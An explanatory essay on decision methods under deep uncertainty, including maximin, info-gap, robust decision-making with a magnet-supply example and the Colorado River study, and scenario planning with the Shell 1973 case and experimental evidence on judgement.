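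Ellsberg noticed that rules like his tend to favour whatever people are already doing, because they think they know its risks. He added that this confidence may be self-deceptive. A firm that has bought from one country for twenty years may put the chance of an embargo at 0% to 5% out of habit, and the rule will then favour continuing to buy there. These rules are easiest to defend for large, one-off decisions where well-informed people agree on a range of probabilities but not on a number within it, and where someone other than the plan's supporters has set the range.

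### How wrong can the best guess be?

In info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the planner starts with a best guess and a result that would be good enough, then works out how far the guess can be wrong before each plan falls short of that result. The plan that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

Suppose the manufacturer's best guess is a 5% chance of an embargo and it needs an expected value of at least €60 million. Staying meets this target if the chance is below 15.5%, and splitting meets it up to about 24%. Moving out never meets it, so the firm splits. If the firm needed only €40 million, moving out would be the most robust plan, because it would meet the target whatever the chance of an embargo. If it needed €70 million, staying would be the most robust by a small margin. The method therefore suits managers who are surer of the result they need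 than of the odds.

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has called info-gap a "voodoo decision theory". His main objection is that it searches outwards from a best guess, which is likely to be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. The search also stops at the first failure. A plan that missed the €60 million target only when the chance of an embargo was between 20% and 22% would therefore rank below splitting, which misses it whenever the chance is above 24%. Few plans fail in such a narrow band, but a plan that depends on many uncertain quantities can fail in unexpected places.

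Sniedovich has also proved that info-gap is a form of maximin applied near the best guess. In *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, he complains that some self-described experts on uncertainty do not know about worst-case analysis. Ben-Haim replies that his method looks for acceptable results, not the best worst case, and that an unlimited search for the worst case would always find a disaster. His defence works if there is evidence for the guess, such as a base rate from comparable countries. If someone chose 5% only because a spreadsheet needed a number, the firm learns very little from the distance to it.

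### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians think all of these rules are a mistake. They argue that a person who chooses consistently acts as if they had probabilities, even if they have never written any down. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, dismissed minimax rules as "ill-founded", though he had proposed minimax regret himself. He thought that careful study of which decisions are defensible leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities.

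In the supply table, with tariffs at 15%, moving out is the best plan only if the chance of an embargo is above 42%. A firm that moves out because of maximin is therefore acting as if an embargo were at least that likely. If its managers would find a 42% forecast absurd, they have reason to reconsider the move.

Ellsberg has an exasperated critic raise another Bayesian complaint, that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities at their proper weight, so considering the worst case again counts it twice. His cautious decision-maker answers that he would back his best estimate if he were betting pennies, but he knows how little evidence supports it and wants protection when the stakes are high. Ellsberg also found that many thoughtful people, including Savage, kept their preferences after he explained that they broke Savage's rules.

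The caution causes more trouble when news arrives before the choice is final. Ellsberg described another urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black. But they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Making yellow a winning color improves both bets equally, so under Savage's sure-thing principle it should not reverse the preference.

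Suppose that such a person will win $100 if the ball is yellow, and can also name red or black as a second winning colour. If they have to name it before the draw, they name black, which gives them a two-in-three chance of winning. If they first learn that the ball is not yellow, they name red, because the chance of red is now at least one in three, while the chance of black could be zero. Before the draw, this plan amounts to betting on "red or yellow", and its chance of winning could be as low as one in three. By their own rule, they should pay up to $33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.

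A company that calculates expected values from one set of probabilities never loses by learning something for free. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) think most economists would find an aversion to information absurd. Someone with this aversion could commit in advance to betting on black, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that sticking to such a plan can mean basing later choices on sunk costs.

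This objection matters a great deal to a firm that will review its suppliers every year. Such a firm would do better to write down a rough probability and update it, even if it then leaves a wide margin for error. The objection hardly matters to a firm that signs a ten-year contract it cannot revise.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that Ellsberg's results reflect a habit of refusing bets on unknown odds. The habit is sensible in ordinary life, where whoever offers the bet may have rigged it, but people apply it even to an urn that nobody has rigged. On this view, caution is rational when an opponent sets the odds but a mistake when nature does.

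Political decisions often involve an opponent, and Bayesians can allow for one by letting the probabilities depend on the plan, as in the case of the French stockpile. If relying on one country raises the chance of an embargo from 5% to 15%, staying is worth 61, while splitting, which leaves the chance at 5%, is still worth 73.5. One manufacturer is probably too small to affect a foreign government's decision, but a country that buys nearly all its magnets from a rival may well affect the rival's decision, and should expect the rival to look for its weakest point.

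## How does robust decision-making work, and does it help?

The supply table compares three plans in three futures, while robust decision-making (RDM) compares plans in thousands of futures. Its users try to improve the plans as well as choose between them.

Robust decision-making (RDM) grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of combat. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, each side's forces were roughly known and the voyage left weeks for analysis. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from an unreliable model.

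RDM's developers later answered that a model that cannot predict a war may still show which plans break down easily. The British won, but they lost a ship to an unexpectedly effective missile attack. Planners could have asked beforehand whether the fleet could cope if the missiles worked well, without having to predict the attack.

### One plan in 1,000 futures

An RDM study starts with four lists. For the manufacturer that buys all its magnets from one country, they might look like this.

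| List | For the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Goals | Earn at least €30 million over the next five years |
| Levers, which the firm controls | The size of its magnet reserve and its choice of suppliers |
| Uncertainties, which it does not control | The tariff, the length of an embargo, and what it would earn in open trade |
| Relations | How the levers and uncertainties together determine its earnings |

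The relations are usually a computer model, but here a single formula is enough. Suppose each percentage point of tariff costs the firm €2 million and each month without magnets costs €20 million. The firm's first plan is to keep its supplier and hold enough magnets for three months. If it would earn €S million in open trade, then with a tariff of t per cent and an embargo of m months it earns S − 2t − 20 × (m − 3) million. The last term drops out if the embargo is shorter than three months.

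In a future where S is €100 million, the tariff is 10% and an embargo lasts two months, the firm earns €80 million and meets its goal. If the tariff is instead 30% and the embargo lasts six months, it loses €20 million.

A computer repeats this calculation for 1,000 futures, each with a different mix of tariff, embargo and sales. The analysts choose the range for each uncertainty and leave out combinations they consider implausible, such as a year-long embargo with no tariffs. Suppose the plan misses its goal in 200 of the 1,000 futures.

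### Scenario discovery

To use a list of 200 failures, a manager needs to know what they have in common. Scenario discovery searches for a short rule that separates the failures from the successes. The "scenarios" it produces are groups of simulated futures, unlike the written stories that planners also call scenarios. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes the results as regions of a model's inputs that people can interpret.

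Suppose the search returns the rule "embargo over three months and tariff above 25%". Analysts call such a rule a box, because on a chart of tariffs against embargoes it marks out a rectangle. This box holds 180 futures, and the plan fails in 150 of them. Two numbers describe how good the box is:

- Coverage is the share of all the failures that the box contains, here 150/200, or 75%.
- Density is the share of the futures in the box that are failures, here 150/180, or 83%.

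The plan fails in 20% of all 1,000 futures, but in only 6% of the 820 futures outside the box. The rule leaves out sales in open trade, which were less useful for distinguishing failures from successes.

A larger box usually catches more failures but also takes in more successes.

| Rule | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
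| Embargo over three months | 260 | 160 | 80% | 62% |
| Embargo over three months and tariff above 25% | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Embargo over five months and tariff above 35% | 70 | 70 | 35% | 100% |

A common algorithm for this, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with a box around all the futures. It tries cutting a thin slice off each end of each variable's range, keeps the cut that leaves the highest density, and repeats. The analyst then picks a box from the resulting series. A manager who wants to know what to protect against needs high coverage, while one who wants a reliable alarm needs high density.

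With many variables and few failures, the algorithm can find a pattern that arose by chance. Analysts can check for this by rerunning the search on random halves of the futures and seeing whether it picks the same variables.

### Revising the plan

The box suggests holding a larger reserve, which would carry the firm through a longer embargo. Suppose a six-month reserve costs €8 million more. In the future with a 30% tariff and a six-month embargo, the firm would then earn €32 million instead of losing €20 million.

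Suppose the analysts run the new plan through the same 1,000 futures and it fails in 90. They then look for a new rule that describes those failures. The rule might be that the tariff is very high, a problem that no reserve can fix but a second supplier might. The analysts can repeat this process several times. With more choices to make, there are too many plans to test. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, point out that 12 choices with ten settings each make a trillion combinations, so analysts often use algorithms that search for good plans.

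The managers then have to decide whether the larger reserve is worth its cost. Suppose it earns the firm €40 million more on average in the futures inside the box and €6 million less in those outside. It is the better plan on average if the probability p of a future inside the box satisfies 40p > 6(1 − p), so p must be above about 13%. The managers can debate whether a long embargo with high tariffs is that likely without estimating any other probabilities.

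They should not treat the 18% of simulated futures that fell inside the box as a forecast, because that share depends on the ranges the analysts chose.

The managers may also change the question at this point, for example by deciding that €30 million is too ambitious or by asking for a plan that hasn't been tested yet. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, calls this back-and-forth "deliberation with analysis" and sees it as a way for people who disagree to learn from one another.

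### The Colorado River

The US government recently used these methods to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire at the end of 2026. Hydrologists expect the river to carry less water but disagree on how much less.

The federal agency that manages the reservoirs used to estimate the percentage chance that Lake Powell would fall too low. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that this percentage can change a great deal with the river flows that planners assume, so it gives little comfort when nobody knows which flows to assume. (DMDU stands for decision-making under deep uncertainty, the family of methods to which RDM belongs.)

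For the new rules, the Bureau tested each plan in 1,200 futures running to 2060. Each future combined one of 400 sequences of river flow with one of three starting levels for the reservoirs. The Bureau scored each plan by the share of futures in which the plan met a goal. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. The dam needs at least 3,490 feet to generate electricity.

The Bureau then used PRIM to find the droughts that made each plan fail. One plan, called Supply Driven, was likely to miss the 3,500-foot goal if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over its worst ten years. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so people who disagree about the climate can all accept that the plan would probably fail if that drought happened again.

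The Bureau also put a version of the tool online. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 plans of their own. According to the Bureau, the tool played a major role in shaping the shortage and water release rules in Maximum Operational Flexibility, another of the five plans in its draft.

In 2023 the Bureau of Reclamation expected to adopt rules that would last about 20 years. Its *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) instead proposes a ten-year framework, with detailed rules that officials rewrite about every two years. The Bureau attributes the change to uncertainty in the basin and the failure of the seven states sharing the river to agree, so the modelling was at most part of the reason. The government approved the framework in August 2026, when both lakes had just reached record lows, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior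 Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

The modelling did not settle who should get less water. People can agree on the conditions in which a plan fails and still disagree about who should accept cuts to prevent it. Burman, who manages the Central Arizona Project, which supplies water to Arizona cities, rejected every plan in the draft as disproportionately harmful to the state in *CAP submits lengthy comments to the federal government*.

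### Defence and foreign policy

RDM began with war games, but few military uses have been published. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the mix of bombs and missiles that American aircraft should carry, which depends on wars nobody can foresee. RAND presented the study as a proof of concept, so it is evidence that analysts can apply RDM to such a problem, but not that the Pentagon bought different weapons as a result. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) recommended that the US Air Force use RDM to choose which new capabilities to develop. Both studies come from RAND, so they are weak evidence of demand outside it.

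Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019) reached a related result using info-gap theory. They modelled a government that divides its budget between defence measures without reliable probabilities of war, and found that wanting a plan that tolerates errors shifts spending from some kinds of defence to others.

RAND's study of terrorism insurance is closer to political forecasting, because its answer depended on how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. Congress renewed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in December 2007, after the study came out, but it had also renewed the Act in 2005, so the study may have made no difference. Published uses in diplomacy, such as designing sanctions, are hard to find.

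### Climate policy across 100 models

A study of climate policy gives an idea of how far a robust choice can differ from a best guess. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models of the climate and the economy by combining published components, including five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models and five estimates of the damage from warming.

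They worked out the best path for cutting emissions in each of the 100 models, then tested every path in every model. They chose among the paths by minimax regret, which picks the path whose largest shortfall from any model's best path is smallest. The chosen path reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the 100 paths get there later, and 30% only after 2100.

The policy that did best on average, with all the models treated as equally likely, reached zero nearly 30 years later than the minimax-regret path. The minimax-regret path was also stricter than the best policies in approximations of two widely used models, DICE and GIVE. Across the 100 models, its peak warming averaged 2.2°C and never exceeded 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and model, peak warming averaged 2.6°C and reached as high as 5°C.

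The cautious path is stricter because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes caused on average four times as much regret as an equal shortfall, and the largest regret was about 15 times as high. The worst cases came from models in which warming slows economic growth permanently, instead of reducing output only in the year it happens. Economists disagree about whether it does, but minimax regret gives the possibility great weight because the consequences would be terrible.

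The researchers also chose the plan with the smallest average regret, and emissions again reached zero in 2050. They take this as a sign that the result does not depend on worst cases. But if regret and welfare are in the same units, the plan with the lowest average regret should also have the highest average welfare, because the best possible result in each model is the same for every plan. Yet the two rules gave dates nearly 30 years apart, probably because of how the researchers converted welfare into regret or because they limited only one of the rules to the 100 paths. Some of the gap may therefore come from the method and not from caution.

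The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It leaves out climate tipping points and includes few estimates of what cutting emissions will cost. The governments in its models never change course as they learn, though real ones could. It stress-tests 100 fixed plans but does not go on to design better ones, as a full RDM study would.

### Evidence from practice

Most published examples are demonstrations. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) reviewed 37 case studies of infrastructure planning from 2010 to early 2020, 19 of which used RDM. About 80% demonstrated a method or explored it as research, rather than planning for a particular decision-maker. The reviewers did not trace whether any of these later affected a decision.

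Of the 37 studies, 28 were about water. Nearly all the studies included changes in the climate or environment, but only 3% of the documents included uncertainty about policy. The reviewers searched only for infrastructure, so they would have missed military studies. But roads, power stations and dams all depend on governments, so the lack of attention to politics is still striking.

None of the studies took account of an organisation's goals and culture when describing the problem. The water company's board may never approve a plan that looks robust on a computer. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich relied on published documents, which often leave such things out, so the people involved in the studies may have known more about their organisations than they wrote down.

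Use of these methods was still limited in 2026. Schlumberger and colleagues attribute this partly to scattered guidance, and compiled a catalogue of 16 software tools and 28 other resources, including guides and games. Only nine of the 28 resources cover RDM, and only five give in-depth technical guidance. Three of the tools can handle every stage of the analysis. The researchers assume that people would use the methods more if they could find them, and some of the researchers helped develop items in the catalogue.

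This is doubtful, because American intelligence agencies neglected their prediction market even though few officials thought it hard to use. An RDM study takes an organisation much more work than reading a market price, since someone has to build the model and managers have to attend the meetings.

*Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems* (2025), another recent assessment, examines whether the methods can represent problems in which several uncertainties interact and one measure changes the effect of another. It proposes two criteria and tests a set of methods on a simplified case. The assessment may help an analyst choose a method, but a simplified case cannot show whether the methods improve real decisions.

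No published study appears to compare how organisations that used RDM fared with how similar ones that did not use it fared. Researchers have tested some of its charts and tools in laboratories and, less often, with real planners. Those tests can show whether people understand the charts or choose differently, but not whether their plans hold up years later.

A proper comparison would be difficult because robust plans are meant to help in bad futures, which most organisations will not meet. A firm that bought a six-month reserve and saw no embargo would seem to have wasted €8 million, even if the purchase was wise. Researchers would need many similar decisions and perhaps decades of results. The case for RDM therefore depends mainly on its logic and on findings that people could check for themselves, such as the 11.9 million acre-feet.

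### Who chooses the futures?

The simplest objection to RDM is that its results depend on which futures the analysts include. This is clearest when they rank plans by the share of futures in which each succeeds. Suppose plan A succeeds in 90% of wet futures and 20% of dry ones, while plan B succeeds in 70% and 50%. If the analysts include 700 wet futures and 300 dry ones, A ranks first, succeeding in 690 futures to B's 640. If they include 400 wet and 600 dry, B ranks first, with 580 to A's 480.

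Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports that some experts and water managers had this complaint about the Colorado River draft. They thought its flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change. The Bureau had deliberately included flows outside the historical record, and it says its scores are for comparing plans, not chances of success. But the example above shows that the comparison can change too.

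The threshold at which a plan fails depends less on which futures analysts include than its score does. Adding hundreds of dry futures would lower the Supply Driven plan's score, but it would probably only slightly change how severe a drought must be for the plan to fail. Analysts should therefore rely more on the conditions in which a plan fails than on how many of their futures meet those conditions.

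Analysts can also look for futures that would prove their conclusions wrong. An early RDM study, which Lempert still uses as his example, compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology. It used 1,611 futures from a model with 30 uncertain inputs. The combination did better except where clean technology spread easily without help and climate damage was small. The analysts then had a computer search the inputs they had not examined for a future that would overturn this conclusion, and it found none.

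Such a search can find only what the model can produce. If the manufacturer's model has no term for a blockade that stops shipments from every country, running it more times won't show that a second supplier could fail as well. In a political decision, it is worth asking the plan's opponents to add their own futures and terms.

### Crises without a model

Nobody can model a government in a crisis as well as engineers can model water flowing through a dam, but RDM can often do without such a model. An organisation that wants to protect itself from a political event mostly needs to model itself. The manufacturer's model, for example, contains no theory of why China would impose an embargo. It takes the length of the embargo as an input and calculates only what each length would cost the firm. The terrorism-insurance study treated Congress's actions the same way.

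Robust decision-making does not work when the plan is meant to influence the other side. A government considering sanctions needs to know how the target will respond, so the model has to predict that response. Analysts can program several rival theories, for example that sanctions make the target's leaders back down or that sanctions rally the public behind those leaders, and look for a policy that does tolerably under each. But if the theories are crude, running the model thousands of times only makes the results look more precise. Analysts would be more honest to present a table of four policies and three possible responses.

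Another obstacle is that few ministries have the resources to build a detailed model during a crisis. RDM borrows from an older method, assumption-based planning, which needs no computer. RAND developed it to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners write down the plan, list the assumptions that would make it fail if wrong, and mark those that could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime.

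The company with staff in a country where a coup is possible might plan to fly them out at the first sign of trouble. This plan assumes that the airport stays open, that the company has a day or two of warning, and that staff will go when told. Coup leaders often close airports, so the first assumption is the weakest. The company could arrange a route by road, or move families out earlier. It could work this out in an afternoon's discussion, and a simulation might add little.

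### Does RDM waste what forecasters know?

A Bayesian would say that giving a mild tariff and a year-long embargo equal attention throws away what good forecasters know. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions when the future is so uncertain can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. That is a good reason not to start with a forecast, but it doesn't justify ignoring one.

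In RDM, people can bring in probabilities after the stress test. The manufacturer only needed to know whether the chance of a long embargo with high tariffs was above or below 13%. As with the decision to evacuate staff, even a wide forecast is enough if its whole range is on one side of that figure.

The break-even is still approximate, because the average gain of €40 million depends on which futures the analysts put in the box. The reserve would look better with a box of year-long embargoes than with a box of four-month ones. Forecasters can also help by estimating how long an embargo would last if one began.

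Leaving probabilities out altogether can mislead decision-makers. A minister who sees a chart of failures may assume that a large red area means a large risk, when it may only mean that the analysts tested many extreme futures. The minister may also dismiss a small area that contains the most likely crisis.

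## Does scenario planning improve judgement?

A robust decision-making study needs a model, even if it is only the manufacturer's single formula. Scenario planners instead write fairly detailed stories about three or four different futures, usually without probabilities, and ask how the organisation's plans would turn out in each. By 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest American companies said they used the method.

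### How the method works

*A Better Crystal Ball* (J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, Foreign Affairs, 2020) traces scenario planning back to planning for nuclear war at RAND. When RAND first tried to calculate a nuclear strategy, it recommended sending ageing bombers without bombs to overwhelm Soviet air defences, because the United States could not make enough bombs to arm them. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, grew frustrated with such calculations. No general had fought a nuclear war between two superpowers, so he wrote imaginary ones for planners to study and called them "ersatz experience". In 1961 he left RAND and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold his methods to companies, including Shell.

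Planners now usually start with a decision and a date, such as where a manufacturer should buy its magnets until 2032. They list the forces that could affect the result and pick the two that matter most and are hardest to predict. Combining the two extremes of each force gives four possible futures. The planners write a story about how each future comes about, often by working backward from the outcome. Then they test the current plans against each story.

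For the magnet manufacturer, the two uncertainties might be whether China keeps exporting and how quickly other countries build magnet factories.

| Story | How it comes about | Stay with China | Split purchases | Move out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old habits | China keeps exporting, and its low prices drive new rivals out of business | Earns the most | Pays extra for a second supplier that may close | Struggles to find enough magnets |
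| Buyers' market | China keeps exporting, and governments subsidise factories elsewhere | Does well | Does well | Does well at a slightly higher cost |
| Squeeze | China stops exporting before other countries have built much | Stops production | Runs at part speed | Competes with every other buyer for a few magnets |
| Two blocs | China stops exporting when factories elsewhere are ready | Stops production until it finds new suppliers | Carries on | Carries on |

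In the earlier supply table, the €45 million earned by moving out in an embargo depended on the firm being able to buy magnets elsewhere. In the Squeeze story it may not be able to, because everyone else wants the same magnets. The firm might therefore decide to sign a long contract with a supplier outside China now.

Pierre Wack, the French economist who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1970s, thought planners should first separate what is uncertain from what is already settled. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. People downstream have not yet seen the water, but floods will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Similarly, because mines take years to open, the magnet manufacturer can already list most of the mines that could supply it in 2030.

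Wack thought a four-way grid was of little use on its own. He had made one for Shell's French company, combining plentiful or scarce natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged French oil market, and found that it led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies.

### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

In the 1960s Shell planned with a system that projected six years ahead and assumed steady growth. Its own long-range studies suggested this growth could not last. In 1971 Wack's group gave senior managers four scenarios with different rates of economic growth, oil taxes and amounts of coal and nuclear power. The managers did not know what to do with them, and Wack concluded that the scenarios had only restated uncertainties everyone knew about.

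His team then studied what each oil-producing government would want. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would gain by leaving oil in the ground. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so it would want higher prices more than higher output. No country had both large reserves and a strong reason to pump them as fast as the industry expected. The team concluded that the producers would limit supply long before the oil ran out.

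In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios. In one, a supply disruption coincided with talks on oil taxes due in 1975. The other explored what would have to happen to avoid a disruption. One version of it required what they called three miracles: large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to use up their reserves for money they did not need, and no wars or accidents while nobody had spare capacity.

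Management asked the larger operating companies to test their strategies against the disruption and agreed to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. But by Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios.

By 1973 the planners thought a disruption was certain and were unsure only about when it would come, how high prices would go and how governments would react. They added two "phantom" scenarios, in which it came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The embargo came that October, about two years sooner than the 1972 scenarios had assumed, and oil prices quadrupled.

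### Did the scenarios make Shell money?

Shell (2013) says the 1973 scenarios brought it gains "running into the billions of dollars", because it sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. This is the company's own claim, made forty years later.

In the doctoral thesis *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) questions the link between the scenarios and Shell's financial success. Fosbrook argues that business journalists and publishers built up Wack's reputation as a visionary, and cites former Shell staff who call it an urban legend that scenarios let the company anticipate the oil crises. Two of them, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future.

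Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, welcomes Fosbrook's scepticism but concludes from Wack's papers that his forecasts did influence Shell. British government records also suggest that scenarios affected how Edward Heath's government responded to the energy crisis. However, Turnbull notes that other oil companies also warned governments about shortages. The historian Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), mentions a 1967 study in which BP foresaw that action by OPEC, the producers' cartel, would limit supply.

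The records support a modest version of the story. Shell's planners understood why producers would restrict oil, told managers and governments so, and persuaded some of them before the embargo. They succeeded mainly because they analysed the producers' interests well, and that analysis could equally have supported a single forecast with an uncertain date. This is also only one famous case, and Shell's scenarios later missed the fall of the Berlin Wall, according to Schoemaker and Phadnis's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2025).

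### Experiments on confidence and choice

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students.

The management scholar Paul Schoemaker ran the first study, published in 1993. He asked MBA students to estimate quantities that mattered to a business, such as its profit margin or market share, and to give a range around each estimate. After using scenarios, the students gave wider ranges. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this was probably an improvement. But the study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they were thinking about the questions again.

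Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did use a control group, and found the opposite. Psychology students forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none. This experiment measured confidence in a single number, while the other measured a range. People can accept that more outcomes are possible and still become more confident in the one they think most likely. The calibration course for Canadian analysts also affected ranges and true-or-false answers differently.

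Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently, for example as a gain instead of a loss. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions.

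Phadnis and colleagues studied experts facing real decisions in workshops at an American state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. Company heads, government planners and others judged investments such as highways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert answered a questionnaire a few days before the workshop, then spent the morning on one scenario with a small group. In the afternoon the groups compared their results, and everyone answered the questionnaire again.

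At the port, average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, though experts changed 70% of their individual answers. There was no control group, so it is unclear whether some of those answers would have changed without the workshop.

Working with one scenario shifted experts towards investments that suited it. When they changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. This comparison is partly circular because the same experts had voted on which investments were useful. Experts who were certain at the start changed only about 36% of their answers.

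At the federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, before and after a scenario workshop. The share of answers that committed money to specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and the share that chose one of the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%. This is the best evidence that scenarios affect experts' plans, but the experts may have guessed what the organisers hoped to hear. The questionnaire described how flexible each option was, and the experts had just discussed which investments worked in only some scenarios. The 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 people. Flexibility costs money, so the change was an improvement only if the experts had undervalued flexibility before.

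Two other experiments suggest that scenarios affect choices. In *Testing the scenario hypothesis* (2017), people used either scenarios or forecasts to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Those who had scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, people played a business game they could win only by changing strategy. Players who had imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to the winning one, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Since the game rewarded switching, it cannot show whether scenarios also make people abandon strategies they should keep.

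### Why detailed stories seem likely

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* gives evidence that scenario exercises can distort judgement. He asked specialists to imagine in detail the different ways a country's future might unfold, and to judge how likely each was. Their probabilities for outcomes that could not happen together then added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger in the open-minded experts who otherwise forecast best, probably because they could see the merits of more stories.

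Suppose an analyst works through four stories about rare earths, exactly one of which must come true, and gives them probabilities of 45%, 35%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 130%. Cutting each by 7.5 percentage points brings the sum to 100% and improves the total Brier score for the four forecasts by 0.0225, whichever story comes true. But this does not correct the analyst's bias towards the most vivid story.

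People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it happening. A detailed story makes the event easier to picture by giving it a cause. But each added detail is one more thing that has to happen, so it can only make the whole story less likely. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is about 17%.

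In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave a probability about three times as high, though its scenario included the suspension of relations and so could not be more likely. Scoblic and Tetlock warn that people may likewise think a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

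Schoemaker knew about this bias and thought scenarios could make use of it. Most planners are too sure that the future will resemble the present, so a vivid story about a different future may correct their overconfidence by making that future seem more likely. This may explain why his students gave wider ranges. Relying on this correction is risky when someone needs a numerical estimate, because nobody knows whether the two errors will cancel out.

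The bias also gives a lot of influence to whoever runs the workshop. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes studies in which managers, executives and students first saw real but one-sided views of the business environment. These views dramatically changed the scenarios they then wrote.

### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock suggest combining scenarios with forecasts. Scenarios cover so many futures that they give a government little help in choosing between policies, while a forecast of one event covers too little. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore want planners to write, for each scenario, a cluster of questions that will have clear answers fairly soon. Forecasters put probabilities on the answers, and planners watch which scenario looks increasingly likely from the forecasts.

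Their example is a RAND study with four scenarios for China in 2050, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. Questions for the Triumphant scenario included whether China would control the island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Each question has to be precise enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means.

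Intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs since at least the early 1960s, and Scoblic and Tetlock think their clusters of forecasting questions would work better. Analysts can read whatever they expect into vague signs, but precise questions make this harder. Using several different questions reduces the damage if one turns out not to matter. A forecast can also rise months before an event, giving planners an earlier warning.

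The answer to a question is more informative when its probability differs more between scenarios. China did not take Itu Aba in 2020, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023. These answers provide little evidence about 2050, because a takeover of the island and growth above 10% were both unlikely in every scenario.

The analyst could more usefully ask whether China will extend its pause on rare earth export controls by at least six months in January 2027. The starting probabilities below are only illustrative.

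| Scenario | Starting probability | Chance of a long extension in this scenario | Probability after a long extension | Probability without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting deal | 30% | 80% | 80% | 9% |
| Repeated short extensions | 50% | 10% | 17% | 64% |
| An embargo | 20% | 5% | 3% | 27% |

To get the last two columns, the analyst multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that answer in the scenario, then scales the results to add up to 100%. A long extension would be good evidence of a lasting deal, while its absence would make an embargo somewhat more likely. The analyst can also use a change in the forecast before the decision. If news raised the chance of a long extension from its initial 30% to 60%, the probability of a lasting deal would rise from 30% to about 51%.

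The method's weak point is the third column, which someone has to guess. The method also requires a probability for each scenario, which many scenario planners refuse on principle to give. The real future may not match any of the scenarios. Scoblic and Tetlock thought that even the best forecasters did little better than chance on questions three to five years ahead. Tetlock's later results on nuclear weapons and borders suggest that this is too pessimistic for some subjects, so a cluster could include some questions about events further ahead.

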